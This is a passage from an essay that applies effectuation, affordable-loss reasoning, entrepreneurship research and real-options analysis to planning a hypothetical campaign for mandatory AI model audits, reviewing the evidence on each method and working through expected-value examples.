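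By about the third recording, she noticed that the experts disliked market research. They turned out to distrust almost any kind of prediction, including people's predictions of what they themselves would do or want. A paper in the *Effectuation Publications Library* reports that over 63% of 27 expert entrepreneurs, or about 17 people, used effectual reasoning more than three-quarters of the time. These entrepreneurs had already succeeded and were working on a problem on paper, so we can't tell from the study whether this reasoning made them successful.

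### The steps

An effectual planner begins by listing who she is, what she knows and whom she knows. Sarasvathy leaves money off this list because people who start with money soon start thinking about how little they have. The planner then asks what she could do with what's on the list, and the answers may be ordinary. She picks one by asking what she can afford to lose on it and whether it would be worth doing even if it failed, and she can get this far in a day.

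Then the effectual planner talks to people. She asks openly, perhaps for advice or for help in making something together, whereas someone making a pitch already knows what she wants and from whom. Anyone who commits real resources becomes a partner and gets a say in the goal. Each commitment gives the venture more to work with but also narrows what it can become, since the partners have agreed to something specific.

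When something unexpected happens, the planner asks what it makes possible. Sarasvathy notes that Bill Gates and Paul Allen got the IBM deal that made Microsoft because a competitor had brushed off a meeting with the company. After each surprise or new commitment, the planner takes the inventory again and repeats the process, until the goal has become definite or she has lost as much as she was willing to lose. Sarasvathy argues that the losses from failure will be small, but she doesn't promise that the process will work.

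### Control in place of prediction

Sarasvathy's central claim is that, to the extent people can control the future, they do not need to predict it. In her example, someone who always carries an umbrella can ignore the weather forecast.

In the 2024 book she says, more modestly, that people can do without predictions to the extent that they work with things already under their control. The difference matters to anyone who wants a law passed. The Audit Campaign's staff control whether they offer to run a trial audit, but they don't control how the legislature votes. They can do without a forecast of that vote only if they would be satisfied with some result that doesn't depend on it.

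Sarasvathy, Robert Wiltbank and other colleagues developed a grid that treats prediction and control as separate, so people can rely on either one, both or neither. Planners usually assume that better prediction gives them more control. The labels below are from Sarasvathy's 2024 version, and the last column applies them to the Audit Campaign.

| Approach | Emphasis on prediction | Emphasis on control | What the staff would do |
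|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | high | low | estimate the odds of each step and spend where the money adds most |
| Adaptive | low | low | make short plans and react quickly to whatever legislators do |
| Visionary | high | high | decide that audits are the future and push until they arrive |
| Effectual | low | high | build a trial audit with whoever commits to it |

A planner's place on the grid depends on what she believes she can predict and control, and she may be wrong. Sarasvathy reports that expert entrepreneurs, when in doubt, treat the future as unpredictable. She compares this to the presumption of innocence, since courts are bound to make some mistakes and the presumption settles in advance which kind they prefer. One founder explained to her that trusting a bad forecast is expensive, whereas someone who wrongly thinks a market is unpredictable soon finds out. He added that if a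 market really is predictable, smarter people with more money will probably enter it, so he would rather be elsewhere.

His second reason doesn't carry over well to politics. A founder can leave a predictable market to richer rivals, but the Audit Campaign can't find a national legislature that AI companies have overlooked. Some of what it needs to know is also easy to predict, such as when the next election is and how many votes a bill needs, and ignoring these things on principle would be a mistake.

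### Affordable loss against expected value

*The Affordable Loss Principle* (Sarasvathy, 2006) describes someone who is thinking of leaving a well-paid job to start a company. He has $250,000 and estimates the company needs $2 million. If he reasons causally, he has to raise the other $1.75 million before he can begin. Effectual reasoning starts instead with what he can afford to lose, which he decides is $250,000 and two years, and he designs a company he can start with that.

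This rule can disagree with expected value. Suppose he would earn $300,000 over the two years if he stayed in his job. He gives the company a 10% chance of making a $3 million profit, and otherwise he loses his savings. The company's expected value is

0.1 × $3,000,000 − 0.9 × $250,000 = $75,000,

so on expected value he should keep the job. Under the affordable-loss rule, he asks whether he could bear to lose the savings and the two years' pay, and whether he would still be glad to have tried. If so, he starts the company. His answer would be the same if the chance of success were 1%. It would also be the same at 17%, where the company becomes the better choice on expected value too.

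The disagreement can also go the other way. Say another company has an even chance of making a $5 million profit but would cost $1 million, which he would have to borrow against his house. Its expected value is $2 million, but he can't afford to lose the house, so he turns it down or looks for a cheaper way to start. Richard Branson found one for his airline, Virgin Atlantic, by asking Boeing to lease him a couple of planes that he could give back if the venture failed.

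Sarasvathy saw the same habit when she, Simon and Lester Lave compared entrepreneurs with bankers. The entrepreneurs started from a low level of risk and looked for ways to increase the return, while the bankers started from the return they wanted and looked for ways to reduce the risk.

The rule is attractive because it requires the planner to know so little. To estimate the profit, the founder has to guess what customers and competitors will do, but to set his limit he only has to know how much money he has and how much he is willing to lose. *Affordable Loss* (Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues, 2009) predicts that people who use the rule will start more ventures, including some with a negative expected value, and lose less when they fail. It also predicts that they will invest too little in the ventures that succeed, and so may miss the biggest wins in markets where growth takes a lot of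 money quickly. That is a serious drawback for anyone who pursues long shots, since a few big wins have to make up for all the failures. For example, a campaign that had budgeted only what it could afford to lose might run out of money a month before a close floor vote.

The rule also doesn't determine which affordable project a planner should choose. If the Audit Campaign can lose $500,000 and ten projects cost that much, it can afford any one of them. Sarasvathy favors projects that partners will commit to and that are worth trying even if they fail. But she also argues that when the gains are uncertain in Knight's sense, the loss from not starting may be arbitrarily large. Pascal's mugger could use the same argument to ask for money. A fixed limit would protect the rest of the campaign's funds, but it could still lose the full $500,000 to him.

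*Toward a theory of affordable loss*, an exploratory study of seven ventures on Curaçao, separates what people are able to lose from what they are willing to lose. Willingness can depend on where the money came from. Dew and colleagues suggest that people risk an inheritance more readily than the same sum in savings, and that they find time easier to lose than money because its value is vaguer. Both tendencies should worry a small AI safety organization when it sets its limit. Its staff may treat donations as a windfall, and if dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, six months of an expert's time may be the most valuable thing it has.

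Dew and colleagues also want the planner to commit in advance to quitting, or at least to seriously considering it, once she reaches the limit. They suggest that students risk only half of their affordable loss so that they can try again.

Their favorite example, Tom Fatjo, only partly fits the rule. Fatjo was an accountant in Houston who borrowed $7,000 for a garbage truck in 1970. For more than a year he got up at four in the morning and collected garbage for two hours before going to the office. Then he left accounting and eventually built a billion-dollar waste company. Keeping his job for that first year limited his losses. But in his own account of the sleepless night when he decided, he committed himself to the garbage business "whatever it takes", which sets no limit on what he might lose. Dew and colleagues concede that such fervor can lead to financial ruin, and say that a limit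 fixed beforehand can restrain it.

### How the audit law could become an insurance requirement

The Audit Campaign has its bill drafter, two model testers and the insurer that wants advice, along with contacts on a legislative committee and a reputation for independence from the AI companies. Its staff could write a model bill or train auditors, but they prefer a trial audit because the two testers would learn what an outside auditor needs to see even if nothing else came of it.

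The board decides it can lose $500,000 on the trial. That covers $200,000 in cash and $300,000 for three people to work on it for half a year, at the organization's usual $200,000 per person-year.

Two partners then commit. The insurer puts in $300,000 and promises that, if the trial goes well, it will require similar audits of every AI developer it insures. A developer that hopes for cheaper insurance offers access to its models and the help of two engineers, on condition that the findings stay confidential. Neither partner cares much about a law. Halfway through, the auditors find a security flaw that could affect other developers' models, and two more insurers ask to join. The staff treat this surprise as a new resource and accept both insurers. By now the staff and all their partners are working towards an insurance requirement, and they have not discussed the floor vote for weeks.

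The builder would call this a gain, with good reason. The ranker's list contained only the law and the manual, and scoring them more carefully would not have added a third project. The staff found the insurance requirement by talking to people. The requirement doesn't need a majority in the legislature, a court to uphold it or an agency with money to enforce it. The staff also know more about their partners than any forecaster could have told them, because the insurer has already paid.

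The ranker would want to know how much the new goal is worth. Suppose that spending the rest of the $6 million on it would raise the chance of a widespread insurance requirement from 5% to 30%. The board values the requirement at 20, against 100 for the law, because a developer could avoid the audits by going without insurance. The gain is then

(0.30 − 0.05) × 20 = 5,

compared with 3 for the original campaign. But if the developers' lawyers extend the confidentiality clause until nobody outside can learn which models failed, the board might value the requirement at only 8. The gain would be 2, and the organization would have drifted from its mission. The dividing line is a value of 12.

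The staff could not have learned from the effectual procedure which side of that line they were on. Sarasvathy admits that people without firm goals can reach dead ends, though she sees effectuation as a way of finding goals worth pursuing. Finding goals this way is often good enough for a business, because a founder who sets out to sell games and ends up selling training courses has done well if customers buy them. An AI safety organization can be flexible about whether it wants a law or an insurance requirement, but not about whether dangerous models get caught. It also has no customers who will leave if it stops catching them.

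Its board will also find it hard to tell from outside whether the staff are adapting sensibly or just enjoying the company of their new partners. Researchers have a related problem, because effectuation is a theory about how people think, and Perry (2012) notes that it is complex to derive consistent, observable behavior from it.

One of Sarasvathy's own observations suggests a partial remedy. She found that expert entrepreneurs are flexible about what they want but clearer about their values, which they tend to express as things they will not do. The Audit Campaign could write down a few of these before it meets any partner. For instance, it will not let a developer veto an auditor's conclusion or keep secret whether a model passed. The developer's engineers could still keep the technical details confidential, but the campaign would already have excluded the clause that would have ruined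 the project.

Letting partners choose themselves creates a harder problem, because the developers keenest to help design an audit are likely to be those that expect to pass it or hope to make it easy. Sarasvathy describes effectuation, approvingly, as a kind of collusion in which suppliers, customers and even rivals make a new market together. She cites the makers of horse carriages, some of whom survived the arrival of the railroads by retooling their factories to build railroad cars. But an audit is supposed to find faults that the developer may prefer to hide, so the staff should be slower than an entrepreneur to give a partner a say in the goal, even if this means a smaller trial.

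### From one organization to AI risk as a whole

In 2019 Matt Goldenberg tried applying effectuation to AI risk in *How to Understand and Mitigate Risk*. Planners who rely on forecasts, he wrote, might estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how many safety researchers it would take to be ready, and then hire them. An effectual planner would ask how to change the timeline and look for a contest in which effective altruists have an advantage over their adversaries. If their advantage is a large supply of capable people willing to give up money and power, perhaps they should run for local office and pass municipal laws that require machine learning teams to have safety teams.

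Goldenberg called this plan ridiculous and used it only to show that different ways of handling risk can lead to very different policies. It is also only partly effectual. It starts from what a group of people have, but no partner has committed anything and nobody has decided how much they are willing to lose. Most towns also have no AI laboratory for a local politician to regulate.

His doubts about the method are more useful than the plan. At first glance, effectuation seemed to him better suited to risks to a person or a group than to risks to the whole world. A founder can pass some of his risk to an investor who can afford it, but it isn't clear who could take on a risk to all of society. The affordable-loss rule has the same limitation, because it caps the Audit Campaign's spending but not the losses everyone would suffer if AI systems took over.

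Goldenberg also thought effectual planners give up flexibility in exchange for certainty. He contrasted a founder who gets customers to pay before she builds the product with one who runs many small experiments and avoids big contracts. When a reader questioned the contrast, he said it matched his experience but that he wasn't sure it held in general. The contrast would hold for the Audit Campaign if a legislator offered to sponsor the bill during the trial audit, because three of its ten staff would be busy keeping a promise to an insurer.

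In the same year, *An Effectual Model of Collective Action for Addressing Sustainability Challenges*, by Sarasvathy, of the University of Virginia's Darden School, and A. Ramesh, extended the theory to problems that people have to solve together. In the problems it deals with, everyone may be better off if all contribute, but each person is tempted to leave the work to others. A causal planner would try to predict who will contribute, while an effectual planner looks for people who will commit something now that they can afford to lose, then uses what they bring to attract others.

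Commitments can replace predictions here because people who keep their promises make themselves predictable. Sarasvathy learned to drive in Mumbai, where she found the traffic almost impossible to predict, and was astonished by how orderly traffic was when she visited Germany. Drivers at a traffic light don't have to guess what the others will do, as long as everyone has agreed to obey the light. Similarly, the six legislators who were each waiting for a colleague to sign the audit bill could promise in writing to sign once a stated number of others had, so the staff would no longer have to guess their thresholds.

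How far this could go with AI companies depends on what they are asked to give up. A developer that accepts outside audits before its rivals do might lose a few weeks on each release, a delay it could probably survive. One that stops training more capable models might go out of business, so few will volunteer to go first. A halt is also unusually easy for others to undermine. Audits at half of the leading developers would still catch some dangerous models, but if half of them stopped training, the other half could still build the dangerous system the halt was meant to prevent.

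## What studies of entrepreneurs show

The builder's method and most of the evidence about whether it works come from research on entrepreneurs. That evidence would settle the builder's argument with the ranker only if it showed that founders who start from their means do better than founders who rely on predictions. The reason they do better would also have to apply to people trying to pass a law.

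### Experts and students on the same problem

Sarasvathy's recordings of expert founders had no comparison group. *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compared 27 experts with 37 business students. Both groups thought aloud while working on the same imaginary game company, and a coder who didn't know the hypotheses counted what they said.

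| What people did while thinking aloud | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Said they did not believe the market research | 56% | 5% |
| Worried about cost or limited money | 89% | 43% |
| Considered the venture as a whole, beyond the question asked | 78% | 11% |
| Brought up partnerships | 55% | 10% |
| Thought of a target market that the problem had not listed | 45% | 5% |

Many of the experts who rejected the figures wanted to learn by doing business. One would have started selling before he had a product, saying "my market research would actually be hands on actual selling." These experts didn't rely on intuition instead, and both groups rarely mentioned it.

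These differences are large, but it's hard to say what caused them. The experts were on average 27 years older than the students. They also talked more, which gave them more chances to mention everything on the list, but that alone probably doesn't explain why they mentioned costs more than five times as often per person. Dew and colleagues suspect the students' courses. An MBA program teaches people to pick a market from forecasts and then work out how to reach it, so the differences may reflect business training as much as expertise. The study also couldn't test how experts handle surprises, because nothing unexpected happened in the exercise. *Marketing under uncertainty*, by Sarasvathy, Read and colleagues, also compares 27 experts with 37 managers who had little experience of starting companies. These are probably the same 64 people, so the paper shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

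The more serious problem is that Dew and colleagues chose experts who had already succeeded. They found them on a venture capitalist's list of the hundred most successful entrepreneurs and among the national winners of an Entrepreneur of the Year award. Founders who had reasoned the same way and gone bankrupt were on neither list. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted.

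The missing founders could reverse the conclusion. About 17 of the 27 experts in Sarasvathy's original research reasoned effectually most of the time, which is odds of 17 to 10. To find out whether this helped them, we would have to compare those odds with the odds among everyone who starts a company:

relative chance of success = (17 ÷ 10) ÷ (effectual founders ÷ other founders).

If only 30% of all founders reason effectually, the ratio is 1.7 ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or about 4, so effectual founders are four times as likely to succeed as other founders. If 63% do, the ratio is 1 and the two groups are equally likely to succeed. If 80% do, it is about 0.4, and effectual founders are less than half as likely to succeed. We can't tell from the study which of these is true, because it didn't sample founders in general.

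Persistence can also look like skill. The experts had started an average of seven companies each, but needed to have taken only one public to qualify as experts. If every company had a 5% chance of going public no matter how it was run, someone who started seven would have a 30% chance of qualifying.

### Investors who prefer control

Knowing how people's ventures turned out would be more useful to a planner. In a 2009 study, Robert Wiltbank, who helped develop the grid of prediction and control, and three colleagues surveyed 121 angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. These investors had backed 1,038 ventures and exited 414, usually at a loss, but a fifth of the exits had returned more than 100% a year. To measure how much each investor relied on prediction and on control, the researchers described an imaginary software venture and asked what the investor would do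 next.

Investors who emphasized control had significantly fewer losing exits, but the number of very profitable exits did not differ significantly. How much an investor relied on prediction made no significant difference to either. This is the best evidence so far for the builder, since it concerns real money, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The analysis adjusted for the number of ventures each investor had backed but not the number they had exited, and an investor who keeps struggling companies will have fewer recorded losses for a while, whatever their judgment. The investors also filled in the questionnaire after they knew their results, and losing money on several start-ups may well lead a person to conclude that they have little control.

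Big wins matter more to anyone who pursues long shots. In slides on the Oregon legislature's website, Wiltbank reports that 10% of angel investors' exits produce 90% of the cash they get back. The survey provides little evidence about big wins, because its analysis of outcomes covered only 70 investors. Taken at face value, its results suggest that someone with a fairly strong preference for control (one standard deviation above average) had about 0.2 fewer big wins than the average investor, who had 0.8. The margin of error runs from about 0.5 fewer to 0.2 more, so such a preference might eliminate more than half of an investor's big wins or slightly increase them.

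### Adding up the surveys

In most later studies, researchers ask business owners how they make decisions and how well their firms are doing, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two things are unrelated.

Read, Song and Smit (2009), in *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance*, combined data on 9,897 new ventures from articles in a single journal. They had to use variables from earlier work that seemed close enough to effectuation's principles. According to Supamontri, in *Insights into the effectuation entrepreneurial approach of small artisan entrepreneurs in Thailand*, three of the principles were associated with better performance, but affordable loss was not.

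Supamontri's doctoral thesis includes a meta-analysis of 39 papers published between 2011 and 2021, which found an average correlation of 0.24 between effectuation and performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of founders who are more effectual than average also perform better than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That difference would be large enough to matter if effectuation caused it.

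The results behind the average vary enormously. The thesis's figures imply that about 96% of this variation comes from something other than sampling error. Some of it probably comes from asking the same person to rate both his methods and his success, since a cheerful owner may rate both highly. The thesis lists a correlation of 0.30 for performance in general among 3,411 firms, but −0.01 for net profit in another sample from the same researchers. A later paper by some of the same researchers found 0.04 for net income. These are only two of 116 results, but a flattering self-assessment should affect them least.

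Affordable loss again does poorly. Of its 21 results in the thesis, eight are negative, and the median is 0.07. A defender of the rule can fairly answer that it is meant to limit founders' losses when their businesses fail. Surveys of firms that are still in business can't show whether it does, because they leave out founders who failed.

Other reviews are no more decisive. Chen, Liu and Chen (2021), in *The effectiveness of effectuation*, found a positive effect on average and a stronger one in older firms, which is surprising because the theory is about starting new firms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of decision-making styles (effectuation logic and causation logic) on firm performance*, combined 31 studies covering 11,600 cases. Effectual and causal reasoning were both associated with better performance, effectuation slightly more strongly. Both methods may work, or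 capable founders may do more of everything, including planning and finding partners. If the second explanation is right, we can't infer from either correlation what would happen to an ordinary founder who switched methods.

The newest review, *Effectuation and Causation Decision-Making*, which cites work from 2025, found no effect. Of the 8,696 articles its search returned, only 12 had the complete data it required. Their overall effect was −0.03, well within the range of chance (p = 0.82). The review still concludes that both kinds of reasoning can improve performance, which doesn't follow from that result. Twelve studies are too few to outweigh the earlier reviews. At most, the surveys support a small advantage for effectuation, which might disappear if researchers measured performance from company accounts instead of opinions.

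### Whether anyone can test the theory

Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015), in *Effectuation as Ineffectual*, argued that effectuation had received too little empirical testing and critical analysis. They thought the theory described what entrepreneurs do without properly explaining it or making clear when the theory applies.

The theory's developers replied in the same journal with *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)* (2016), which calls the article a positivist critique of a pragmatist theory. Roughly, a positivist wants a theory to make predictions that observations could refute, while a pragmatist asks whether it is useful to the people who act on it. Reuber, Fischer and Coviello also replied, in *A Process Perspective on Evaluating and Conducting Effectual Entrepreneurship Research*, treating effectuation as a theory of how a process unfolds. Arend and his coauthors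 still insisted that any theory that claims to be scientific has to meet the same standards.

The replies may well be fair to effectuation as a description, since a historian can explain how a company grew out of its founder's contacts without claiming that contacts make companies succeed. But a board deciding how to spend $6 million wants to know whether the method gets better results, and calling it "useful" makes a claim about results that someone could check.

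The theory is testable, and tests of parts of it have had mixed results. Wiltbank and his colleagues predicted that investors who favor control would put less money into each venture, because they would be thinking about what they could afford to lose. These investors did not put in less, but they did have fewer failures, as the researchers had also predicted.

It is harder to measure which entrepreneurs are effectual. Chandler and colleagues, in *Causation and effectuation processes* (2009), built the most widely used questionnaire and tested it on two samples of entrepreneurs in young firms. It has separate questions about experimentation, affordable loss and flexibility. But commitments from partners, the feature that most changed the Audit Campaign's plans, turned out to be part of causal reasoning as well. A founder who signs up a supplier in advance could be letting the supplier reshape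 her goal or following a plan she already had, and she would give the same answer on the questionnaire in both cases.

Some critics object that effectuation greatly overstates entrepreneurs' power over events. This objection applies even more strongly to a campaign that can't choose its legislature.

### Trials that taught founders to test their ideas

The evidence on business planning has much the same weaknesses. Two studies from the early 2000s, both of new Swedish ventures, reached opposite conclusions about whether plans help. In 2010, Jan Brinckmann and colleagues combined studies covering about 11,000 small firms and found that firms that planned did better, but that planning helped new firms less than established ones. That makes sense, because a shop that has been open for ten years can base its plan on past sales. A campaign for the first law of its kind is more like a new firm,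 because it has no comparable record to plan from.

Randomized trials can do better than surveys. If researchers randomly choose which founders get training, the two groups should start out about equally talented. If they also follow everyone, including founders who give up, they avoid survivorship bias. Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and two colleagues published the first trial of this kind in 2020, with 116 Italian start-ups. Both groups got ten training sessions on how to collect feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. The researchers taught one group to behave like scientists, which meant setting out a theory of why their idea would work, deriving hypotheses that could turn out to be false, and testing them rigorously before deciding what to do. Founders in the other group assessed their ideas in whatever way came naturally.

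Over about a year, the founders who had learned the scientific method earned more revenue. They were also more likely to pivot, or switch to a substantially different idea, but not more likely to give up. In 2024 Camuffo, Gambardella and others reported on four trials with 759 firms. In this larger sample, the training did make founders more likely to give up. It also tended to make them pivot a few times, rather than never or over and over.

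These results partly support the ranker. Founders did better when they had to state what they expected and then check it, which is what she wants the Audit Campaign's staff to do. But the trials didn't train founders to trust untested forecasts. Many of Sarasvathy's experts would recognize the approach of a founder who predicts that six of twenty shops will place an order and then visits them. The main difference is that this founder wrote down her prediction beforehand, so she can't decide later that two orders were encouraging.

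The board could ask the staff to do the same. Before the trial audit, the staff might write that if insurers want audits, at least two of the five largest will put money in within six months. If only one does, the staff would have to reconsider the theory. If they hadn't set that number beforehand, they would probably call that one insurer a promising start.

No trial appears to have taught effectuation to one group of founders and prediction to another and then compared their companies. The closest evidence is a laboratory experiment on betting. People who dealt with uncertainty by trying to control it were more willing to accept a bet after a good outcome, and less willing after a bad one, than people who tried to predict it. The two approaches therefore affect how people respond to results, but the experiment didn't test which one makes a company more likely to succeed.

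The trials with founders also provide very little evidence about improbable successes. Suppose one start-up in a thousand becomes enormously successful, and some training doubles that to two in a thousand. That training might be worth more than everything else an incubator does. But in a trial with 759 firms, we should expect only about one such success across both groups. Researchers would need around 47,000 founders to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The trials can measure ordinary success over a year or so, but a method that improves ordinary success could still be bad at producing rare, enormous successes, perhaps because it makes people abandon strange ideas too early.

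### Overconfident founders and uncertain judges

Founders are poor judges of their own odds. In a 1988 survey, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg asked 2,994 new business owners about their chances of success. They found that 81% put their own chances at seven in ten or better, and a third said success was certain. Only 39% gave odds that good to other businesses like theirs.

Overconfidence is a problem for both planners. The ranker can't rely on a campaign's founder to estimate its added probability, because he will probably overstate it. The builder doesn't need his forecast, but she needs an accurate view of what the staff can control, and people who overrate their chances may well overrate their control too. Overconfidence also makes success stories misleading, because if thousands of people ignore bad odds, some will succeed anyway and advise others in their memoirs to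 do the same.

Even experts struggle to predict which start-ups will do best. William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm gave start-ups when they first considered investing with how the investments eventually performed. In 2014 they reported a correlation of about 0.1. With a correlation that low, the higher-scoring half of the companies would contain about 53% of the better-performing half. The scores may be more useful than this suggests, because the firm had already turned down the ideas it considered hopeless, and it may be much easier to spot a hopeless idea than to rank the decent ones.

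A foundation that compares applications from AI safety organizations has a harder job than those venture capital partners, who found out within several years which companies had made money. A grantmaker may never find out which projects reduced the risk, so she has little opportunity to learn that her scores are poor.

### Hidden failure

Little of this research carries over directly to AI safety, because expertise depends on feedback. Dew and colleagues point out that years of experience alone predict performance poorly, and that skill in one field may be useless in another, as a neurosurgeon's would be in a grocery store. The experts they studied had each started several companies and seen the results. Hardly anyone has campaigned for several AI laws, and even fewer have learned afterwards which of those laws prevented a disaster.

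A company whose product is useless to customers will sooner or later run out of money. A safety project can carry on for years without doing any good. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* calls this hidden failure. A project can have users, citations and funding while having no effect on the risk, or making it worse, and the people running it may not realize. They might have picked a problem that has little to do with catastrophe, or a solution that doesn't solve it even when they carry it out well. The article sums up the difficulty in an equation:

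impact = adoption × effectiveness.

Adoption is how widely people take up the work, and effectiveness is how much it helps when they do. An ordinary company can succeed through adoption alone, because it only needs customers who keep paying. A safety project needs both, and its effectiveness is harder to see than its adoption.

The Audit Campaign could fail in this way while reporting better results every year. Say that 30% of leading developers agree to a strict audit, which has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model. A dangerous model from a randomly chosen developer then has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance of being caught. To get more developers to sign up, the staff gradually drop the tests that companies dislike. Participation rises to 90%, but the audit now catches only 10% of dangerous models, so the chance of catching one falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The public is less protected than before,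 but the campaign's donors would see only that participation had tripled.

The staff could pay an outside team to plant faults in a test model, without telling the auditors where they are, and count how many the auditors find. Planted faults may be easier to find than those in a dangerous system, so a good score wouldn't prove much, but a bad one would be strong evidence that the auditors would miss real faults. The staff would have the result in weeks. Advocacy is harder to check this way because there is no test version of a legislature to try it on.

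One reader of the article thought it overstated how much harder it is to have impact than to make a profit. So many people are trying to get rich that most of the easy ways to do it are gone, while far fewer are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another reader agreed and added that people who are bad at making money soon have to stop. If both are right, AI safety may have good opportunities that would already be gone in a market, as well as many projects that would have closed in one.

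### Does AI safety need more founders?

In 2025 an organizer of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, argued that the field gives researchers and writers too much status and founders too little. By his figures, trainee applications were growing 1.8-fold a year and mentor applications 2.2-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, trainee applications would grow almost sixfold in three years, while the number of working researchers would roughly double. He wanted more people to start organizations that could employ researchers, and funders to stop holding back young organizations that want to grow. He also thought that the skeptical, cautious people who worry most about AI rarely start companies. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he is a founder.

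His figures suggest a shortage of places, but existing organizations could also reduce the shortage by hiring, and the figures don't measure whether the new places would be useful. To the objection that the field lacks good ideas to hire people for, he answered that several research agendas could absorb more talent. If ideas were the bottleneck, he said, funders should back many new ones and expect a few big hits. That is reasonable if somebody can recognize the hits. Venture capitalists don't have to recognize them early, because financial returns eventually show which investments succeeded.

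Two people connected with BlueDot's start-up incubator proposed founding companies as a way around this in 2026. They argued that founders learn from their revenue whether anyone wants their product, while a grant-funded researcher can spend years on the wrong problem as long as she persuades grantmakers and colleagues that it matters. They thought that start-ups are no more likely to fail than other safety projects, and that founders can at least tell when they have failed. A company can also raise money from investors who have never heard of AI safety, and put its product into the systems that banks and hospitals already use.

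They are right that revenue exposes a certain kind of failure, but the term it measures in the equation is adoption. A bank will pay for software that stops its chatbot from insulting customers, but it has no reason to pay more if the same software also makes an AI takeover less likely. Revenue could even pull a company away from its purpose, as with the audits that got easier to pass. One critic replied that safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse. The response was that Anthropic, the strongest example, has both sped up AI development and used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that there are too few other cases to establish a pattern. That is a fair answer to the claim of near inevitability, but having so few cases also means that nobody has a base rate for how often such companies stay useful.

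Research on entrepreneurs gives neither side of this debate strong support. It shows that a short course can change what founders do, including whether they give up on a bad idea, so an incubator may help more by teaching people to test their ideas than by praising them for having started. It doesn't show that people with a founder's temperament succeed more often, because it mostly leaves out those who failed. Incubators could also test whether they help at all. Most turn away applicants who are about as good as the last few they accept, so they could choose among these borderline applicants by lot and follow both the accepted and the rejected for a few years. They would first have to agree on what to measure, because money raised and people hired would only measure adoption.

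## Staging commitments as options

Abandoning a bad plan helps only if some resources are still uncommitted. If the Audit Campaign commits all $6 million to three-year contracts and advertising at the start, it can't get the money back when it learns in the first year that hardly anyone will support the law. Under real options planning, it would arrange its spending so that it could still act on what it learns.

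A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck stress that companies can't undo most investments and that the results remain uncertain. When a company can't recover a cost and expects to learn more, the right to decide later has value, which the company gives up by investing now.

### What waiting is worth

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A company can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the profits in today's money are as follows.

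| Plan | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $800 | −$200 | $300 |
| Wait a year and build only if the price rises | $773 | $0 | $386 |

Building now is profitable on average, so it passes the test business schools usually teach, but waiting is worth $86 more. If the price rises, waiting leaves the company $27 worse off, because the year of sales it loses is worth more than what it gains by paying for the factory a year later. The whole benefit of waiting comes from the case where the price falls, because the company then doesn't build and avoids a $200 loss.

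The company would have no reason to wait if it could resell the factory for what it paid, and it couldn't wait if it had to build now or never. Waiting is also a mistake if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the loss the company might avoid.

Most of a campaign's spending is as hard to recover as the cost of the factory. Pindyck counts most advertising as a sunk cost, and hiring and training as partly sunk. The Audit Campaign spends almost all of its money on these three things.

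### Waiting or buying a foothold

Pindyck's company learns the new price by waiting. The Audit Campaign will learn some things that way too, such as who wins the next election. But it won't find out whether insurers, security experts and consumer groups would jointly support an audit bill unless it asks them. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017, *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*) give the example of a company entering a new market, which can discover whether customers want its product by selling a little of it there.

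Such a first step can also improve the company's position. In *A real options logic for initiating technology positioning investments* (1997), Rita McGrath argued that a company can make an option more valuable by investing to change the limits on what it can do, ideally in ways its rivals can't copy. The Audit Campaign's trial audit was an investment of this kind, because it got the staff a promise from an insurer that a latecomer might not have got.

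Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to hold back a large commitment but make a small one quickly. Trigeorgis and Reuer call a small project an option only if the early spending secures some claim on a later opportunity, for example through a contract or knowledge that others lack. A legislator's written promise to introduce the staff's draft would count, but a friendly lunch with her probably wouldn't.

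The evidence that companies reason this way is stronger than the evidence that doing so improves their results. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, examined a large sample of pharmaceutical patents and found that the firms' research spending was consistent with options reasoning. This is evidence of how drug companies behave, and they may have other reasons for behaving that way.

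### The audit law in two stages

Suppose the Audit Campaign's backers would pay up to $150 million for the law. Each percentage point of added probability is then worth $1.5 million to them. If the organization commits its $6 million at once and adds three points, the net value is

3 × $1.5 million − $6 million = −$1.5 million.

On these figures, the board should turn the campaign down.

But the three points are an average of two very different situations. The staff think there is a 25% chance that a strong coalition for the law exists and only needs somebody to organize it. The campaign would add 12 points if the coalition exists and nothing if it doesn't, so the average is 0.25 × 12 = 3 points.

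Now suppose the staff can find out which situation they are in by spending the first $0.5 million on approaching possible members. If they find a coalition, they spend the other $5.5 million, and the second stage is worth

12 × $1.5 million − $5.5 million = $12.5 million.

If they don't, they stop. The value of the whole plan is

0.25 × $12.5 million − $0.5 million = $2.625 million.

The staged plan is $4.125 million better than committing at once, although the law is no more popular and the campaign no more skillful. The difference is the 75% chance of saving $5.5 million. Trigeorgis and Reuer describe the total as an expanded net present value, which here is the value of the rigid plan plus the value of being able to stop:

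−$1.5 million + $4.125 million = $2.625 million.

The first stage is unlikely to give a perfect answer. Some groups will sound enthusiastic in a meeting and then do nothing, and others will refuse at first and join later. Suppose the staff reach the right conclusion 80% of the time, whether or not a coalition exists. They will then correctly go ahead with a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and wrongly go ahead with a probability of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. In both cases they spend the $5.5 million, but only in the first do they get 12 points, worth $18 million:

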